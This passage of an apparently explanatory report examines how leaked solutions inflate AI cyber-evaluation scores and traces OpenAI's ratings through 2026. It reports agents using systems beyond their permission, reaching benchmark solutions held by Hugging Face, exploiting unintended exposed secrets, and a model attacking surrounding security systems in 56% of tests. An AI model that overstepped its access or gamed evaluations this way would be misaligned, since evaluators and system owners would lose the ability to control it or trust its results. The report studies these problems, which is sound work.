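Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4%, based on HLE, where the score on all questions was 4 points higher than the score on those without leakage. Only 77 questions had no leakage, so the filtered score alone has a margin of error of about 9 points. On MedQA and MedMCQA, removing the questions with leakage raised the score, probably because the remaining questions were easier.

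The effect of removing leaked questions also depends on the filter. On MedMCQA, removing questions with any grade of leakage raises the score from 87% to 90%, but removing only those where the agent retrieved the answer lowers it to about 85%. The first filter also discards questions where the search results merely listed a suspicious web address.

Counting retrieved answers as wrong probably greatly understates the agent's ability on MedMCQA. The agent retrieved the answers to about a quarter of the questions, and it could probably have answered many of those without looking them up.

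On MedXpertQA, by contrast, the agent retrieved the answer to only 23 of 2,450 questions. Even if those 23 are counted as wrong, search raises the score from 28% to 40%. Undetected lookups could explain that gain only if there were nearly 300 of them, which is unlikely given how few the detector found. The agent therefore seems to have benefited from search without retrieving the answers.

OpenAI found no such clear benefit after filtering its hacking challenges. Both results can be right, because a medical question may depend on a fact found on an ordinary web page, while a CTF solver still has to find and exploit a particular system's weakness.

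## What the finding means for measuring cyber capability

Deep research was the first model that OpenAI rated Medium for cybersecurity, and the looked-up solutions did not affect that rating. OpenAI found that the post-mitigation model met the indicator for Medium without web access. With web access, it missed the indicator for High even when OpenAI left the contaminated rollouts in the score.

This reasoning covers only answers found during the test, since solutions learned in training could have inflated both scores.

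### When looked-up solutions would matter

OpenAI gives no figures for its indicator thresholds in the system card, but 70% on the professional challenges was evidently not enough for a High rating. If the threshold had been 60%, the model would have missed it without browsing, at 47%, and passed it with browsing, at 70%. Under the rules at the time, a High rating would have blocked the release, so the decision could have depended on how many successes came from writeups.

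A comparison between o3 and human experts in biology changed in a similar way. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that a version of o3 trained to comply with unsafe requests scored 43% with browsing on the open-ended ProtocolQA test, compared with 42% for the median expert. Three months later, the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gave that version a lower score, which OpenAI attributed to further work on removing contamination. No model in the new comparison reached the expert median.

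Contamination also distorts comparisons between models. Even without browsing, deep research solved nearly three times as many collegiate challenges as o1. With browsing, it scored 91%, more than four times o1's score, but part of that gap came from deep research's access to the answers. Contamination makes comparisons over time less reliable too, because a model tested later can find more writeups.

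The finding casts the most doubt on claims about how much browsing helps. If the 23-point uplift on professional challenges came from writeups, removing web access from the product would offer little protection, because a real target has no writeup. The uplift would be evidence that removing web access makes the product much less useful to attackers only if it came from other uses of browsing.

### Whether looking things up should count

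OpenAI excludes looked-up solutions because they would not exist for a new challenge.

But people who attack or defend computer systems use the web all the time. Lee and colleagues made this point about human CTF players when they required their agent to search. AISI also gave agents live internet access in some of its simulated networks, because it wanted them to download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a real attacker (OpenAI, 2026, *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*).

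Attackers also rely on published exploits. Many systems run software with known flaws because their owners have not installed the fixes. One of OpenAI's simulated networks is modeled on a small online retailer, and the intended route into it includes a previously documented weakness. Looking up that weakness online would be an ordinary part of an attack.

The importance of the material depends on whether it would work against other targets. A published exploit for a popular hotel-booking program could work against every hotel that still runs the old version, whereas the Night Desk writeup has no other target because Night Desk exists only as an exercise.

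A test can therefore ask two different questions, and they call for different web access:

- Can the model break into a system when nobody has published an attack on it? The model may read manuals and general explanations of hacking techniques, but it should not be able to find anything about the target's particular weakness.
- What could an attacker do with the model to systems in use today? The model needs the open web, including published exploits, and the targets should contain real software with known flaws.

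In both cases, the testers have to keep solutions to the exercise itself out of reach.

CVE-Bench, a public set of known flaws in real web applications, has two setups. In the "one-day" setup the model receives a description of the flaw, and in the "zero-day" setup it receives only a general description of the task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports results for the zero-day setup. But the flaws are public, so a model with unrestricted web access might find the missing description, which would turn the zero-day test into a one-day test.

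### What even a clean CTF score leaves out

OpenAI warned in the deep research report that CTFs do not represent how people conduct cyber operations. A CTF player attempts one well-defined task at little or no risk, receives a hint about the approach, and knows there is a weakness to find. An attacker on a real network may have to chain several weaknesses over a long period, avoid defences, and work out which of many flaws are worth pursuing. OpenAI thinks most challenges test only a small part of one of these demands.

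In a typical reverse-engineering challenge, the organisers give the solver a program and say what to do with it. In a later OpenAI test on a simulated network, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, reverse engineer it and then attack the server. Earlier models succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, succeeded without being given them.

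Repeated attempts are also less risky in a CTF. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and modify, and estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional CTFs. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would risk discovery on a live network.

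### Keeping solutions out of the test

In February 2025, OpenAI said it was investing in ways to block sites that contain test answers, in classifiers to measure the effect of contamination, and in new tests whose answers are not online. For cybersecurity, it planned to expand its CTF collection, write small challenges that imitate known attacker behaviour, and build a "cyber range", a simulated network in which a model must carry out a whole operation.

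The simplest remedy is to turn off web access. OpenAI did this for the CTF results it reported for o3 and ChatGPT agent, citing the risk that the models would look up answers. But without web access, the test no longer measures legitimate research. One cyber range scenario, Firewall Evasion, was designed for a model with browsing because the attack uses a flaw from 2025. OpenAI ran it without browsing, and GPT-5.3-Codex found the flaw by probing the service. A model that needed to read about the flaw would have failed, even though a real attacker could have given it web access.

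Attempts to turn off internet access can also fail. In one of the 2026 incidents that OpenAI describes, its outside testing partner Irregular meant to run CTF-style tests offline, but a configuration error left the models connected to the internet. Allowing access deliberately carries risks too, as some agents in AISI's simulated networks went beyond the systems they had permission to use. In July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop*, OpenAI agents under test reached benchmark solutions held by an outside company, Hugging Face. The reported details suggest that the agents were still trying to complete their assigned task. Testers therefore also need to protect solutions stored on other companies' systems.

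Blocking solution pages preserves more of the web's legitimate uses. Wallace and colleagues had o3 search for every site that held a writeup or source code for their challenges, repeated the search several times, and blocked all the sites it found. They also blocked any page containing a challenge's flag or its name, except where the name was a common security term. They saw no cheating through the browser. But blocking a whole site also removes its useful pages, which could matter if a writeup is on a large code-sharing site.

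With those blocks in place, browsing contributed little. According to a model's classification of the runs, the agent did not try to browse 74% of the time, and it found information that helped it progress only 4% of the time. This fits OpenAI's conclusion about deep research, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison of scores with and without browsing. The agent had also trained on CTFs with the solution pages blocked, so it may have had little chance to learn that browsing could help.

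Filtering transcripts leaves web access unchanged, but it discards runs and requires a reliable way to detect which ones found published solutions. OpenAI did not report filtered capture-the-flag scores for o3, ChatGPT agent or gpt-oss.

Unpublished challenges let models browse freely without finding published solutions. On an unpublished biology test, browsing raised o3's score by 7% but did not help the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI could treat that gain as genuine help from the web. However, experts have to write such tests, and outsiders cannot check their quality or difficulty without access.

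Live competitions, which Lee and colleagues used, supply new challenges that outsiders can inspect. But a developer can't give next year's model the same test under the same conditions, because writeups of the solutions will be online by then.

Simulated networks are closer to real operations than CTFs are. When OpenAI introduced its cyber range in April 2025, neither o3 nor o4-mini could complete either scenario unless it received part of the solution code. These networks take work to build and still omit much of what an attacker would face. OpenAI acknowledges that its scenarios lack the active defences of a well-protected target and have fewer distractions than a real network.

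Tests kept off the web can also contain unintended shortcuts. In two scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex found secrets exposed by a logging service that OpenAI had not meant to be part of the exercise. OpenAI fixed the leaks, but evaluators still need to read transcripts even when a test is kept off the web.

### How OpenAI ran its later CTF tests

OpenAI continued to use public challenges after deep research, but changed how it handled browsing.

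| Model tested | Web access for reported CTF results | Professional challenges | Cybersecurity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research, February 2025 | Off and on, plus a filtered analysis | 47% off, 70% on | Medium |
| o3, April 2025 | Off | 59% | Below High |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Off | Slightly below o3 on a new set | Below High |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | On, with solution pages blocked | Below o3 | Below High |
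| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Not specified in the text | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex | Treated as High |

The percentages are pass@12 scores, and they are not all directly comparable because OpenAI rebuilt the collection for ChatGPT agent, using more recent challenges and removing trivial ones. Models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set, so OpenAI reran o3 and o4-mini on it for a fair comparison.

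For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI reported results only for the professional CTF challenges, citing the models' improved abilities and its investment in more rigorous tests. It did not say whether the model could browse during the challenges, which makes the CTF score harder to interpret, but by then other tests mattered more to the rating.

### The High and Critical ratings of 2026

In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's current framework, a High model removes obstacles to larger-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real attacks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do either, but decided it could not rule this out.

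GPT-5.3-Codex had passed OpenAI's thresholds on three tests: professional CTFs, CVE-Bench and the cyber range. OpenAI says strong results on all three are necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. GPT-5.2-Codex performed equally well on the CTFs, so they cannot explain why only the newer model passed all three thresholds. The clearest difference was on the cyber range, where GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight. A scenario counted as complete if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials.

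The gap on CVE-Bench was much smaller, 90% against 87%. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the difference was about three of 102 attempts. OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to measure consistency, and says GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough for High. If GPT-5.2-Codex missed High because of its CVE-Bench score, looking up a few solutions could have changed the result.

Irregular, an outside tester, ran its own challenges with web search turned on and got mixed results. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. It scored 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, slightly below its predecessor's 75%. It solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which requires planning and carrying out attacks in several stages. These results help explain why OpenAI described the High designation as a precaution.

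The next step up came within seven months. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. It confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. As before, a Critical model finds and exploits unknown flaws, or devises new kinds of attack, without human help, but the flaws must now be in many well-protected critical systems instead of any software.

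Contamination was also a concern with the evidence for that rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. To address the concern, OpenAI then built an internal version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. A model with web access might still find information about these flaws, since they had been disclosed.

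During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and combined them into working attacks. A model can't copy the solution to a flaw that nobody has published, so these findings are much harder to attribute to lookups than a score on public challenges. They are also harder to compare between models, because OpenAI gives no success rate for the expert-led work.

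OpenAI also tested whether Astra would take shortcuts. It used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark involved in the Hugging Face incident, and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark, while Astra never did. OpenAI later cautioned, in a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that observing no failures does not establish that a model will be reliable in other settings.
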